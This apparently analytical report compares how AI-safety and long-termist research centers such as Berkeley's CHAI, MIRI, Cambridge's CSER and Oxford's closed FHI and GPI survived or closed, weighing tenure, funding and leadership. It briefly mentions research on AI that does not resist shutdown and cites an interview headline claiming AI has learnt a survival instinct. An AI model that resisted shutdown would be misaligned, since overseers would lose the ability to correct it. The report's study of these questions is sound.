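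Several insiders put more of the blame on Bostrom. Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter praised his intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of the institute's relations with Oxford. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, described his leadership as autocratic and said he ignored signs of trouble. He had been warned in 2019, when staff listed threats to the institute's survival and many of them suggested administrative obstacles, including a hiring freeze. Sandberg concedes that the institute kept its informal structure for too long as it grew.

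Bostrom considered the letter well-meaning but unwise. It reached the philosophy faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom says it set the institute back by about a year. Cotton-Barratt later said that Bostrom had done a great job of building the institute and that he wrote the letter to help it improve. Bostrom's stubbornness may have protected the institute's independence, and a more accommodating director might have run a safer institute with less original research. But the complaints come from people who worked there and admired much of what he did, so they are hard to dismiss as outside hostility.

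The controversy over the director's email came later. In 1996, when he was 23, Bostrom had written to an online discussion group that black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur while describing how others would hear the claim. He published the email in January 2023 because he had learned a critic was about to do so, and added an apology saying he completely repudiated it. Some of his staff found the apology insensitive. The university investigated and concluded that he was not a racist and that the apology was sincere.

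The email cannot have caused the hiring freeze, which began more than two years earlier. Bostrom says the university told him, when he asked, that it had not influenced the closure. But during his suspension he could not contact his colleagues, and the university would not discuss the institute's future with them because that was a matter for the director. At the least, the controversy deprived the institute of more than half a year in which it might have negotiated. Within a few months of Bostrom's return, the faculty decided not to renew the contracts.

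The institute also suffered from its ties to effective altruism. In 2021 it moved into a building shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and in 2022 some of its staff were in contact with Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who planned to spend heavily on the movement's causes. His business collapsed that autumn, and he turned out to have defrauded his customers. Ough thinks this damaged the institute's reputation, which is likely, but there is no evidence that Oxford cited it. The Berkeley center also took effective altruist money, with no visible trouble from its university.

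At a gathering to mark the closure, Ord said the institute's death had been "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. The order of events suggests that the quarrel over administration came first and was the most important cause. The freeze then reduced the staff for three years, and the controversy over the email left the institute with few ways to defend itself. A director with better relations might have avoided the freeze. But once the faculty had turned against the institute, its short contracts made it easy to close, which supports the fourth premise.

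### The work that left Oxford

The institute did not persist by the definition in the first section, but much of its work continued elsewhere. Sandberg joined the Mimir Center in Stockholm, which his friend Olle Haggstrom (2024) lists among the organizations the institute helped inspire. According to Ough, Ord and some other former colleagues had joined Forethought by 2025. Forethought is a nonprofit in Oxford, outside the university, that studies the transition to highly capable AI. Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on AI safety at the institute, co-founded a company in the same field.

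The institute's leaders had considered leaving too. They discussed becoming independent, joining one of Oxford's colleges, and handing management to a chief executive while Bostrom directed research. Staff were reluctant to give up the Oxford name. Bostrom now wishes he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020.

Allan Dafoe set up a program on the governance of AI at the institute in 2017, and it grew into the largest team there. In 2021, before the institute closed, the team left the university and became the Centre for the Governance of AI, an independent organization. Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's restrictions. This is plausible because it left within about a year of the freeze, but his is the only account of the reason.

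The governance group gave up the advantages of being part of a university, and it lasted longer than the institute, which stayed. It still depends on donors, and if they lose interest, it has no tenured professors or PhD program to keep it going. But it can hire anyone it can afford, and no university faculty can stop it from accepting a grant.

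## Centers and labs that test the explanation

The idea that a professor's post and a department keep a center open came from comparing Berkeley with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so those two cases cannot also test it. If the idea is right, other labs run by professors should last, and other institutes staffed on contracts should fail. Seven more groups that study AI risk or the long-term future have enough of a public record to check, and four of them did not fit this prediction.

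### Twenty-six years without a university

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the clearest counterexample. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, founded it with two donors in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it was renamed in 2013. It is a nonprofit in Berkeley with no connection to the university's departments. For most of its history, it studied the mathematics of how a very capable machine could reason reliably and keep the goals its designers intended.

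MIRI has no tenured professors and no PhD program. It relied on modest donations for years, and later on grants from Open Philanthropy and some large gifts of cryptocurrency. It also survived the failure of its main line of technical research, which it reported to supporters at the end of 2020. In early 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication first. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a book for general readers arguing that building superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

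MIRI is a counterexample to the strict version of the fourth premise. It is less of a problem for the argument about Oxford, where researchers depended on a faculty as well as on donors. MIRI's staff work for the organization that raises the money, so as long as donors give, nobody else has to renew a contract or approve a hire. MIRI's record suggests that short contracts are most dangerous when somebody outside the institute controls them.

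MIRI could also change its purpose without asking anyone. A computer science department would probably not have kept paying a group of theorists while they turned into campaigners. But a center that can change its purpose so easily has lasted in a weaker sense than one that still does what it was founded to do. MIRI still meets the definition of lasting used here, because it has worked under one name since 2013 and its staff and leaders carried over from before the name change.

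### Two institutes at Cambridge

Cambridge has two interdisciplinary centers of the type that should fail if the explanation is right, and both were open in 2026. The older is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats that could cause human extinction. Its founders in 2012 were the Cambridge philosophy professor Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

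Contract researchers do most of CSER's work. Its staff list from early 2025 has a director, a deputy director and at least eight research associates or senior research associates, titles that Cambridge normally gives to researchers paid from grants. The director's post also depends on a donor. CSER (2023) announced that Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University, would become director that July. According to Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge*, a record of a $1 million grant, the funder's support had paid for a five-year director's post, and the center could not have recruited a director of his caliber without it.

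This is nearly the reverse of Russell's position. If nobody renews the funding for the Cambridge director's post, it will presumably end in mid-2028. But Cambridge has already replaced its director, which Berkeley has never had to do, and none of Cambridge's three founders directs the center now.

CSER also seems to have more administrative help than the Oxford institute had. The same staff list names at least five administrators, two of whom also work for the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which groups the university's centers on technology and society. An institute whose researchers are bad at paperwork can survive if good administrators work nearby. Sharing administrators also means that the university doesn't have to ask a philosophy faculty to manage epidemiologists and engineers.

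The center has also begun to look a little more like a department. One of its administrators in 2025 was a postgraduate coordinator, which suggests that it teaches. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a directory entry from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), includes an assistant professor in "Global Risk and Resilience". The entry was online in 2026 and may be out of date, but at least six of the people on it were also on the 2025 staff list. If the center lasts another decade, students and teaching posts may be part of the reason. That would support the third premise, about the shelter a department gives, in a case that otherwise counts against the explanation.

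The center's age is a reason for caution, because at 14 it is as old as the Oxford institute was in 2019, a year before that institute's hiring freeze.

The second Cambridge center is the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which opened in 2016, the same year as Berkeley's. It studies AI from several disciplines, on topics from the transparency of algorithms to the effects of AI on democracy. In 2019 it ran a competition that gave AI systems the kinds of tests psychologists use on animals. The Leverhulme Trust funded the center with a £10 million grant, which CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* called unprecedented. The grant was worth just over $15 million over ten years, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*.

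That announcement put Price and the machine-learning professor Zoubin Ghahramani in charge at Cambridge, with Bostrom leading a partner group at Oxford, Murray Shanahan one at Imperial College London and Russell one at Berkeley. The roughly $1.5 million that the trust gave Russell over ten years was presumably his share, about a tenth of the total. The trust therefore backed contract-staffed institutes at Cambridge and Oxford and a professor's lab at Berkeley, on the same terms and for the same decade. The Berkeley lab and one of the two institutes are still open.

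The Cambridge center has also changed its leaders. Price and Ghahramani no longer run it. Stephen Cave is its academic director, and by July 2026 it had a new executive director, Rachel Adams. Hiring an executive director in the tenth year of a ten-year grant suggests the center expects to continue after the grant ends.

It is less clear how the center will be funded. CSaP's directory entry still describes it as funded by the £10 million grant, and no successor of similar size seems to be public. With a decade of guaranteed money, the center was always likely to last ten years, so the real test will come when it depends on other funding. The Berkeley center reached the same point in January 2026, when the term of its second large grant ended. Comparing the two in 2030 would be much more informative than comparing them now.

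### The Global Priorities Institute

Oxford's Global Priorities Institute studied how people who want to do the most good should choose among causes. It opened in 2018 and, according to the closing notice on its website, closed at the end of July 2025. The notice describes the institute's work at length but gives no reason for the closure.

On paper, the Global Priorities Institute had much in common with its older neighbor, the Future of Humanity Institute. *Senior Research Fellow in Economics*, a Global Priorities Institute job advertisement, places the post in the Faculty of Philosophy, in partnership with the economics department, with a salary of £41,526 to £49,553 and a fixed term of four years. The term is longer than the two or three years usual at the Future of Humanity Institute, but the Global Priorities Institute's researchers still lacked permanent jobs.

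The directors' position was different because both had academic posts that did not depend on the institute. The founding director, Hilary Greaves, was already a professor in the philosophy faculty. Her successor, the economist Eva Vivalt, came from the University of Toronto. Vivalt explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she took leave from Toronto to do the job and would go back in the autumn to teach. The institute was close to the mixed case that would help separate the premises, a center whose leader had a secure job but that had no PhD program of its own. It closed after seven years.

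Vivalt's outside post gave her security but gave the institute very little, since she could return to Toronto. She did leave the institute, for personal reasons by her own account, and the philosopher Adam Bales was due to stand in. A director on leave from another university is in some ways less tied to a center than one whose salary depends on it. Russell, by contrast, has his students and the department that employs him in the same place as his center.

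Money may have been part of the reason for the closure, though the evidence is thin. When Vivalt announced her departure, she said that funding was harder to get than before. She also said that Open Philanthropy was not the only funder and that outsiders were wrong to explain the institute's decisions by its grants. For example, she said the institute had paused a fellowship for PhD students mostly because of how much of the researchers' time it took. She thought much of the work on global priorities had moved to other universities, a sign that the field had matured. Leaders who believe this have less reason to keep an institute open. The date of the closure also fits an orderly wind-down, since Oxford's financial year ends on July 31.

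The institute did not close for lack of output. It had held 20 academic workshops, and three of its philosophers edited a volume of essays on the moral importance of the far future, which came out in the institute's last year. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher there, worked on how to design AI that does not resist being shut down, the subject of the Berkeley center's off-switch paper. The institute's training program for economists who had not yet started a PhD placed 14 people at universities including Berkeley, Stanford, MIT and Chicago.

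The institute had no doctoral program, so nearly all of the talented young researchers it found and trained went to other universities for their PhDs. The Berkeley center has kept some of its interns as PhD students.

The closure also complicates the story of the Future of Humanity Institute. A former researcher there has said that the hiring freeze applied only to that institute, and that the Global Priorities Institute, which shared its faculty and offices, went on recruiting long afterwards. If so, the faculty was willing to renew and hire contract researchers at one institute while freezing hiring at the other, and the contracts alone cannot explain what happened. The two institutes closed within 16 months of each other, the Future of Humanity Institute after a long quarrel and the Global Priorities Institute without any public dispute.

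The explanation correctly predicts the closure of the Global Priorities Institute, but this is weaker support than it sounds because nobody has said that insecure contracts or an indifferent department caused the closure.

### When the professor leaves

Universities seldom announce the end of a professor's lab, so good cases are hard to find. Two AI safety groups whose leaders left are documented well enough to show what happened afterward, and their outcomes differed.

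Samuel Bowman, a specialist in language models at New York University, started the NYU Alignment Research Group in 2022. In his founding post on an NYU site, he wrote that research on language models was feeding into technology with potentially catastrophic risks and that nobody seemed prepared to manage them. He soon went on research leave, which an NYU profile from 2024 dates to the summer of 2022. The profile says he was spending most of his time leading a team at Anthropic, the AI company. He kept advising research at the university but took no new students. In NYU's *Advising and Admissions*, he told applicants for the next two academic years to try other professors in the group.

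The group still exists. NYU (2026) announced in July that the group had joined a network of outside AI safety researchers organized by Microsoft and would receive an unrestricted gift of $25,000. The announcement names Bowman and two assistant professors, He He and Mengye Ren, as leaders. It is doubtful that Bowman is still involved. He writes on his homepage that he led the group "during 2022-24", and his Foresight Institute profile, *Samuel Bowman*, refers to the time "when I was active at NYU".

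The group outlasted Bowman's departure because two other professors, He and Ren, could still take new students. Without them, its name would have faded as the existing students graduated. Joint supervision also helped in individual cases. Bowman and He shared at least one postdoc, who finished in 2024 and became an assistant professor at George Washington University.

The NYU Alignment Research Group has little organization of its own, however. Its page calls it "a set of researchers" and directs readers to their individual pages for publications and funding. The Microsoft gift would pay for a PhD student for three to five months. A group with so few expenses is easy to keep going, and closing it would have little effect because its members would continue the same research in their other labs.

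Tenure lets professors stay when the money runs out, but the first premise leaves out that it also lets them work elsewhere for years and keep the option of returning. Four years after Bowman went on leave, he was still officially an associate professor at the university. During such a leave, the department may be unable to hire a permanent replacement. AI companies were already hiring the Berkeley center's graduates, and they can hire its professors too.

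David Krueger was the only professor in his group at Cambridge, where he was an assistant professor from 2021 to 2024. For part of 2023 he was also a research director on the founding team of what is now the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. He later moved to the University of Montreal, and *David Krueger*, a profile from CIFAR, the Canadian research organization that funds his chair, lists Cambridge as a former post. No one at Cambridge seems to have taken over the group.

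His students did not lose their places. Krasheninnikov, who worked with the Berkeley center before his doctorate, still describes himself as a Cambridge PhD student, supervised by Krueger and Richard Turner. In 2025 the three published a paper on how language models internally represent the order in which they learned things. Another student had Ferenc Huszár as a second adviser and a scholarship from Twitter, according to the Computational and Biological Learning Lab's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*. As at Berkeley, a second adviser and outside money protect the student's degree but do not preserve the group.

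The move did not give the lab a settled home either. According to his homepage, Krueger founded a nonprofit called Evitable in 2025 to organize the public against a race to build superintelligence, and he is on leave from Montreal for 2026 and not accepting new students. His professional network has survived two job changes better than his research group has. His profile at Mila, the Montreal AI institute where he is a member, lists affiliations with both the Berkeley center and CSER.

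Cambridge's professor-led AI safety lab ended after three years, while the university's two interdisciplinary centers have lasted 14 and ten. The lab's closure shows that a professorship, a technical department and PhD students are not enough to sustain a lab when its only professor leaves. Krueger, who led the lab, was an assistant professor without Russell's seniority, so the closure doesn't show that the Berkeley arrangement is weak.

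Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the Berkeley graduate, still heads the Algorithmic Alignment Group in MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, which studies topics such as how machines learn people's values and how recommendation systems affect them. The group has existed for about five years, roughly the length of one PhD, so it has barely had time to replace its first students.

### The cases side by side

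The table adds Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute to the seven other groups. "Years active" counts from each group's founding, or from the professor's arrival at the university if no founding date is public.

| Case | Host | Leader's post | PhD students | Main funder | Years active | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley center | EECS, UC Berkeley | Tenured professor | About 20 | Open Philanthropy | 2016– | Active |
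| MIT Algorithmic Alignment Group | MIT's computer science and AI laboratory | Professor at MIT | Yes | Not published | 2021– | Active |
| NYU Alignment Research Group | Several NYU units | Tenured founder on leave, two assistant professors | Yes | Its professors' own funds | 2022– | Active, on a small scale |
| Krueger's group | Cambridge engineering | Assistant professor | At least two | Not published | 2021–2024 | Professor gone |
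| CSER | University of Cambridge | Director on a five-year post from a donor | Not the main workforce | Several donors | 2012– | Active |
| Leverhulme Centre | University of Cambridge | Executive and academic directors | Not the main workforce | Leverhulme Trust | 2016– | Active, ten-year grant ending |
| MIRI | None | President of a nonprofit | None | Private donors and foundations | 2000– | Apparently active, mostly in policy |
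| Future of Humanity Institute | Oxford philosophy | Professor, security of post unclear | Scholars in other departments | Open Philanthropy in later years | 2005–2024 | Closed |
| Global Priorities Institute | Oxford philosophy | Director on leave from Toronto | No program of its own | Open Philanthropy and others | 2018–2025 | Closed |

Three of the four professor-led labs have lasted, and so have three of the five institutes. The explanation fits five of the nine cases, about as many as random guessing would get right. Without Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute, it fits three of seven.

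The difference between three in four and three in five is too small to mean anything. If form made no difference and the six survivors were scattered at random among the nine groups, the four labs would include at least three survivors 75 times in 126, or about 60% of the time. Even a real difference would be hard to find in so few cases. To distinguish reliably between survival rates of 80% and 60%, a researcher would need about 80 centers of each type, and there have never been that many university groups in this field.

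Simple shares also don't account for age. A lab that started in 2022 has had much less time to fail than an institute that started in 2005. The five institutes have been active for a combined total of about 76 years and have had two closures, or one every 38 years. The four labs have a combined total of about 22 years and one ending. The institutes look safer on this measure, although a single ending is very weak evidence of the true rate.

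Some of the judgments behind the table could have gone the other way. The next table changes one of them at a time.

| Change | Labs that lasted | Institutes that lasted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| The NYU group counts as ended, because it has little money or output in its own name | 2 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Krueger's group counts as having moved to Montreal | 4 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| The Global Priorities Institute counts as professor-led | 3 of 5 | 3 of 4 |
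| MIRI is left out, because it never had a university | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Two of the four changes reverse the result, so that institutes do better than labs. Under the change most favorable to the explanation, every lab survives, but chance alone would still produce that pattern 28% of the time. The evidence is weaker still when measured by age. With the Montreal years added, the labs would have about 24 years without an ending, and if they ended at the same rate as the institutes, they would go that long without one a little more than half the time.

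Counting Krueger's group as having moved is also generous. A lab that follows its professor keeps its leader, its subject and perhaps its name, but it loses its department, a main source of strength according to the explanation. The sample probably makes labs look more durable than they are, because small labs that end leave little record. The two Oxford institutes each left a closing statement and a long list of publications, but when a professor with three students changes subject or joins a company, usually only an old web page remains.

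### What separates the survivors

Other features in the table fit the outcomes better than the difference between labs and institutes does. One is the university, since Cambridge has kept both of its institutes open and Oxford has closed both of its own. This could easily be an accident, because if two of the four institutes closed at random, both would be Oxford's one time in six. This explanation was also made up after looking at the results, so it deserves the same suspicion as the original one. Still, the Berkeley center might have had a different history at another university, even with the same professor and the same employment rules.

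Another factor is how many people can take over. The NYU group had two other professors when its founder left, while Krueger's group had none. Both Cambridge institutes have replaced their leaders, as the Global Priorities Institute did once before it closed. The Berkeley center has five professors with posts in EECS, so it is more like the NYU group than Krueger's. If Russell retired, one of them could keep the center's name and its students. The NYU case suggests that the center might then be little more than a shared name for separate labs.

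Neither feature appears in the four premises, which are about one professor's job security, a supply of students and a department's recognition. Krueger had all three in some measure at Cambridge. Several professors in one place may protect a center better than one professor with a very secure job. The Berkeley center has had both throughout, so its own record is not enough to tell which matters more.

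### Research centers in other fields

Nine groups in one small field are weak evidence of how long university centers last. A better study would follow every center founded in a given year. That is difficult because universities publish lists of their current centers but rarely of those they have closed. A survey of Oxford's current institutes, for instance, would miss both Oxford cases here.

Large public funding programs avoid this problem because the funder knows every center it paid for. The US National Science Foundation has supported Engineering Research Centers at universities since 1985. Each center gets money for up to about ten years and then has to find other funding. The foundation has reported that roughly four in five of the earlier centers were still operating after its support ended, though often on a smaller scale.

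That rate is probably too high for centers in general. The foundation reviews its centers partway through and stops funding some, so those that reach the end of their ten years are the stronger ones. They also work with companies, which can take over part of the cost, but few companies would pay for research on human extinction.

These engineering centers are more like the Berkeley center than like the Oxford institutes, since engineering professors usually lead them and PhD students do much of the research. So if about four in five survive, that is a rough estimate of the survival rate for professor-led centers in technical departments. It doesn't show how contract-based institutes would have done with the same money. It also applies to the years after the main grant ends, which the Berkeley center has only just entered.

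When most centers survive, the survival of one is weak evidence about whether its form helped. Suppose a center like Berkeley's has a 95% chance of reaching its tenth year with steady funding, and an interdisciplinary institute with equally steady funding has an 80% chance. Someone who was 50% confident that the form matters, and then learned that the Berkeley center had reached its tenth year, should raise that confidence to about 54%.

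## Other explanations: Russell's standing, the Bay Area and the growth of the field

Most research centers with steady funding probably reach their tenth year, so the Berkeley center's survival is less surprising than the contrast with Oxford suggests. It may also have little to do with tenure or PhD students. Russell is one of the best-known people in AI, the center is across the bay from OpenAI and Anthropic, and public interest in AI safety rose sharply during the center's seventh year. Any of these might have kept it open even if all its researchers had worked on short contracts.

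### Russell's reputation

Russell was prominent long before the center opened. In 1995, the year his textbook first appeared, he shared the Computers and Thought Award, the main international prize for AI researchers under 35. By 2011, three scientific societies had elected him a fellow. A professor with this record finds it easier to raise money, and Open Philanthropy counted his seniority in mainstream AI as a reason to back the center. His reputation probably helps with recruitment too, since many applicants will have learned AI from his textbook.

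Russell's standing also gets him meetings. Over two days in April 2023, he met a member of the US House of Representatives and the staff of three senators, including Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader. A few weeks earlier, he had discussed AI's risks and opportunities at 10 Downing Street. Russell's 2023 report lists these meetings and calls him "instrumental" in getting recommender systems classed as high-risk in the European Union's AI Act. The European Parliament's 2023 draft classed them as high-risk, but the final law did not, so his access to lawmakers did not always bring lasting influence. Still, that access may reassure donors who care about policy, and a university would probably hesitate to close a center whose director advises governments.

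The honors Russell has received since 2016 are harder to count as a cause of the center's survival, because the center helped him earn them. AIhub's *Stuart J. Russell wins 2025 AAAI Award for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave him the $25,000 award partly for "his leadership in creating the field of AI safety". He did much of that work at the center. The Royal Society and the US National Academy of Engineering also elected him in 2025, according to Hindustan Times.

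A famous director isn't enough to keep a center open. The Future of Humanity Institute closed even though Bostrom had written a bestseller and attracted about as much money from the same foundation. Fame isn't necessary either, since Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk has continued after its well-known founders gave up running it. The explanation fits better if it is limited to fame within the discipline that employs the director. Russell has that, whereas Bostrom was famous mostly among donors and the general public, which seems to have counted for little with his faculty's administrators. But a professor's standing among his colleagues is very close to the recognition in the third premise, so this version is only partly a rival explanation.

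### Why reputation and tenure are hard to separate

Berkeley gave Russell tenure because other researchers thought highly of his work, and he has had both tenure and that reputation for the center's whole life. We therefore can't tell from the center's history from 2016 to 2026 whether it has lasted because of his tenure or because of his reputation.

Comparison with other founders' centers helps a little in separating the effect of tenure from that of reputation. Yudkowsky has no university post, and it is unclear whether Bostrom's professorship could have outlasted his institute. Yet MIRI has lasted 26 years, and the Future of Humanity Institute lasted nearly 19. Well-known founders can evidently keep an institute going for a long time without a tenured job, although both men became much better known after they started. A center led by a tenured professor with no wider reputation would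 be more informative, but such cases are rare in this field because few donors would give a little-known professor millions of dollars.

A professor's reputation makes a year without money less likely, and tenure limits the damage if one comes. Russell's reputation has probably already helped the Berkeley center by attracting its largest donor. The center doesn't seem to have had a year without money, so it may never have needed the protection of his tenure.

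Tenure also lets Russell say what he likes about the AI industry. In a February 2026 Indian Express interview with Sinha, *AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct*, he said that companies would never make AI safe by their present methods, and defended a moratorium on further development until they could make it safe. A researcher on a two-year contract who might soon want a job at one of those companies would have more reason to be careful. Some of Russell's public standing comes from saying things like this, so tenure may have added to his reputation, which is a rival explanation for the center's survival.

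Russell's retirement would separate the effect of his reputation from that of his professorship, because he would give up the post and keep the reputation. If he kept raising money and running the center as an emeritus professor, his reputation would look more important. If the center shrank even though he was still famous and willing to run it, the post would look more important.

### The Bay Area

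The center has many useful neighbors. CHAI's *About* page names five partner organizations, three of them in Berkeley: the university's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, its Kavli Center, and BERI. On the center's roster, *People*, 14 of the 30 affiliates have posts at the university, including one emeritus professor, and can attend seminars without flying in.

At least seven of the 14 graduates in the earlier table were last known to work for organizations with headquarters in the Bay Area, including OpenAI, FAR AI and the center itself. METR, which employs the former student Lawrence Chan, is in Berkeley too. Graduates who stay nearby can supervise interns, give talks and recommend the center to others, even without a formal tie to it.

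The center's location seems to help it more by attracting recruits from elsewhere than by providing local students. The roster lists no Berkeley degree for any of the 13 current interns, who come from places including MIT, Harvard, Cambridge, McGill and the École Polytechnique in France. Some of them may have chosen the center because a summer in Berkeley also lets them meet people at several other AI safety groups, but the roster doesn't show whether they did.

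Being near the companies doesn't give the center much access to their research. According to Hindustan Times, Russell said at a conference in the autumn of 2026 that the people running the companies know their newest systems better than he does, and that he could not judge from outside how advanced the systems were. But the companies can offer his colleagues jobs without asking them to move. The risk of losing researchers to companies is presumably greater in California, though it exists elsewhere too, since Anthropic hired Bowman away from New York University.

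Being in the Bay Area has probably made the Berkeley center larger and livelier than it would have been elsewhere, but there is little sign that location decided whether it survived. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, in a small English city, is four years older and has lasted too. The Berkeley center also didn't need to be near its funder to get its money, since Open Philanthropy, which is based in San Francisco, gave a similar amount to Oxford.

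### Attention and money after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Russell's 2023 report calls this a "turning point" that brought AI's promise and dangers into mainstream discussion, and its list of his media appearances supports that. The list is a selection of 37 articles, interviews and broadcasts by or about him since the spring of 2022, of which five came out before ChatGPT and 32 in the six months after.

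The increase may partly reflect Russell's own actions. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Of the 32 items, 23 appeared after the letter, and several are explicitly about it. Somebody choosing highlights in May 2023 would also naturally favor recent ones, but selection alone probably doesn't explain so large a rise.

Other parts of the center grew more slowly or not at all. ChatGPT brought the center more visitors and journalists, but apparently not more researchers. The center reported 18 affiliates in the spring of 2022 and listed 30 in 2026. Its workshop also grew, and the 2023 workshop was the largest up to then, with the alignment of language models as one of its eight subjects. But the number of new PhD students seems to have fallen after 2022, and the staff shrank from five to three.

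There is also no sign that it brought more money. Open Philanthropy had committed nearly all of its known grants to the center by June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, and the smaller donors on record gave before then too. The center could have received large unpublished gifts, and a few wealthy people probably wrote to Russell after seeing him on television. A new donor who took over when the second big grant ended would be good evidence for this explanation.

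A more basic problem is that the center had already lasted six years when ChatGPT came out, and it had a grant that ran to about January 2026. Growth after 2022 can therefore explain only its most recent years, most of which were already funded. The two Oxford institutes closed in 2024 and 2025, when interest in AI was far higher than it had been for most of their existence. Open Philanthropy was still giving grants for AI safety at the time, so growth in the field doesn't keep every center open.

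Growth in the field can even make a center less necessary. In 2016 a student who wanted to work on AI safety had few places to go, and Russell's group was one of the most respectable. By 2023 such a student could apply to several companies and nonprofits, or to a dozen professors. Leaders of the Global Priorities Institute saw the spread of their subject to other universities as a success. The Berkeley center could one day reach the same conclusion, though it has given no sign of this.

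### Where the founding professors are now

Eight professors were publicly associated with the center when it launched in 2016. The table gives their posts at the time, as the Future of Life Institute listed them, and what has happened to them since. The last column counts the current PhD students on the center's roster who name each professor as an adviser.

| Founder | Post in 2016 | Since then | Current students |
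|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Professor, Berkeley | Still at Berkeley and still director | 11 |
| Pieter Abbeel | Associate professor, Berkeley | Still listed at Berkeley; joined Amazon in 2024 | 1 |
| Anca Dragan | Assistant professor, Berkeley | Associate professor, Berkeley; also a director at Google DeepMind | 1, shared with Russell |
| Tom Griffiths | Professor, Berkeley | Moved to Princeton in 2018 | 0 |
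| Bart Selman | Professor, Cornell | Still listed at Cornell | 0 |
| Joseph Halpern | Professor, Cornell | No longer on the center's faculty list | 0 |
| Michael Wellman | Professor, Michigan | Still listed at Michigan | 0 |
| Satinder Singh Baveja | Professor, Michigan | Still listed at Michigan; has also worked at Google DeepMind | 0 |

Of the four Berkeley founders, only Russell is still there without also having a job at a technology company. Griffiths left after two years. Amazon hired Abbeel in August 2024 along with other founders of his robotics company, Covariant. Dragan had taken charge of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind by early 2024, and FAR AI's profile of her, *Anca Dragan*, still listed both her Berkeley and DeepMind titles in the summer of 2026. Her Berkeley laboratory received its own gift from Open Philanthropy in 2025, so she has not stopped doing research there,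 but her DeepMind job probably leaves her little time for running a university center.

The moves have not obviously damaged the center. Dragan now has more influence on how a major company handles AI safety than she could have had from Berkeley, which is the kind of result the center wanted. But the moves also mean that the people best placed to help run the center have other work to do.

The center's founders outside California also had the conditions in the first three premises. Selman and Halpern at Cornell, and Wellman and Singh at Michigan, were senior professors in strong computer science departments with PhD programs, and Russell described the center as having branches at both universities. Yet no current PhD student on the roster mentions studying at either one, and neither branch seems to have its own staff, workshop or public record. Secure jobs and a supply of students were not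 enough to make the center grow there.

The Cornell and Michigan professors may never have meant to build a center at their own universities. They already had labs under their own names, and Open Philanthropy's grants went to Berkeley. Features common to all three universities cannot explain why the center became established only at Berkeley, which had the grants and a professor who wanted to spend his time on the center.

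### How much of the center is Russell's own lab

The center lists ten professors as faculty, but the student entries on its roster suggest that it centers on Russell. Of the 20 PhD students, 12 name an adviser, and 11 of those name Russell, six as their only adviser and five alongside another professor. Of those five other professors, only Dragan is on the center's faculty. Nika Haghtalab is an affiliate, and Claire Tomlin, Jiantao Jiao and Sanjit Seshia are on neither list. The twelfth student works with Abbeel.

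Russell's exact share of the students is uncertain because eight of them name no adviser. He advises 55% of the center's students if he advises none of those eight and 95% if he advises all of them, which is a majority either way.

Advising at the center used to be less concentrated on Russell. Of the eight former students whose entries name their advisers, five mention another founder. For example, Hadfield-Menell had Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, and Vael Gates worked with Griffiths. Only two of the 12 current students with a named adviser mention a founder other than Russell. If the mix of advisers had not changed, a difference this large in this direction would appear by chance about one time in 20. The sample is small and students write their own entries, but one would expect a shift toward Russell after Griffiths left and Dragan and Abbeel took company jobs.

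Pierson and Chang could reverse this. They joined the faculty more recently, and no student on the roster names either of them yet. New assistant professors usually need a few years to build a group, so the next two or three intakes will show whether they are recruiting for the center or are affiliated with it only in name.

In other ways the center is more than Russell's lab. Eight of the 13 interns name their supervisors, who are PhD students, postdocs and the executive director, Mark Nitzberg, but no professors. The workshop, policy staff and network of affiliates would also be unusual in an ordinary lab. These activities can go on without Russell taking part in each one, although his name probably brings in most of the money and many of the guests.

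The Berkeley center is best described as one professor's research group with a small institute attached. The group supplies most of the students, and the institute supplies the interns, the events and the contacts with other disciplines. This somewhat weakens the contrast with Oxford, since both places depended heavily on one man. The list of founders also makes the center look better protected against losing Russell than it is.

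### Russell's duties elsewhere

Russell also works for many organizations besides the center. At Berkeley, he also directs the Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public. He was co-chair of an OECD expert group on the future of AI, and the OECD profile *Stuart Russell* still connects him with it. In January 2023 the World Economic Forum made him co-chair of its council on AI. According to Chatham House's *Dr Stuart Russell*, he is an associate fellow of the London think tank and works for the United Nations on a seismic monitoring system for the nuclear-test-ban treaty. The ACTION Institute, an institute for AI and computer security in Santa Barbara, lists him as a co-principal investigator in its profile *Stuart Russell*.

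Many of these are light duties typical of senior professors. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) seems to demand more of him. The idea for it came out of the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments met to discuss AI safety. Progress between governments then stalled, and in May 2024 a steering committee under Russell began work on a body to represent civil society, according to the CDAC Network, a humanitarian alliance that has since joined the association. The association legally became a nonprofit that November. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026) reports that it had 136 affiliated organizations by January 2026.

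Russell and Nitzberg lead both the association and the Berkeley center. Russell is the association's president, and Surf Wiki's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI* lists Nitzberg as its interim executive director. Nitzberg runs the center from day to day and also handles outreach for the Berkeley AI Research Lab. The center's roster lists only two other staff members.

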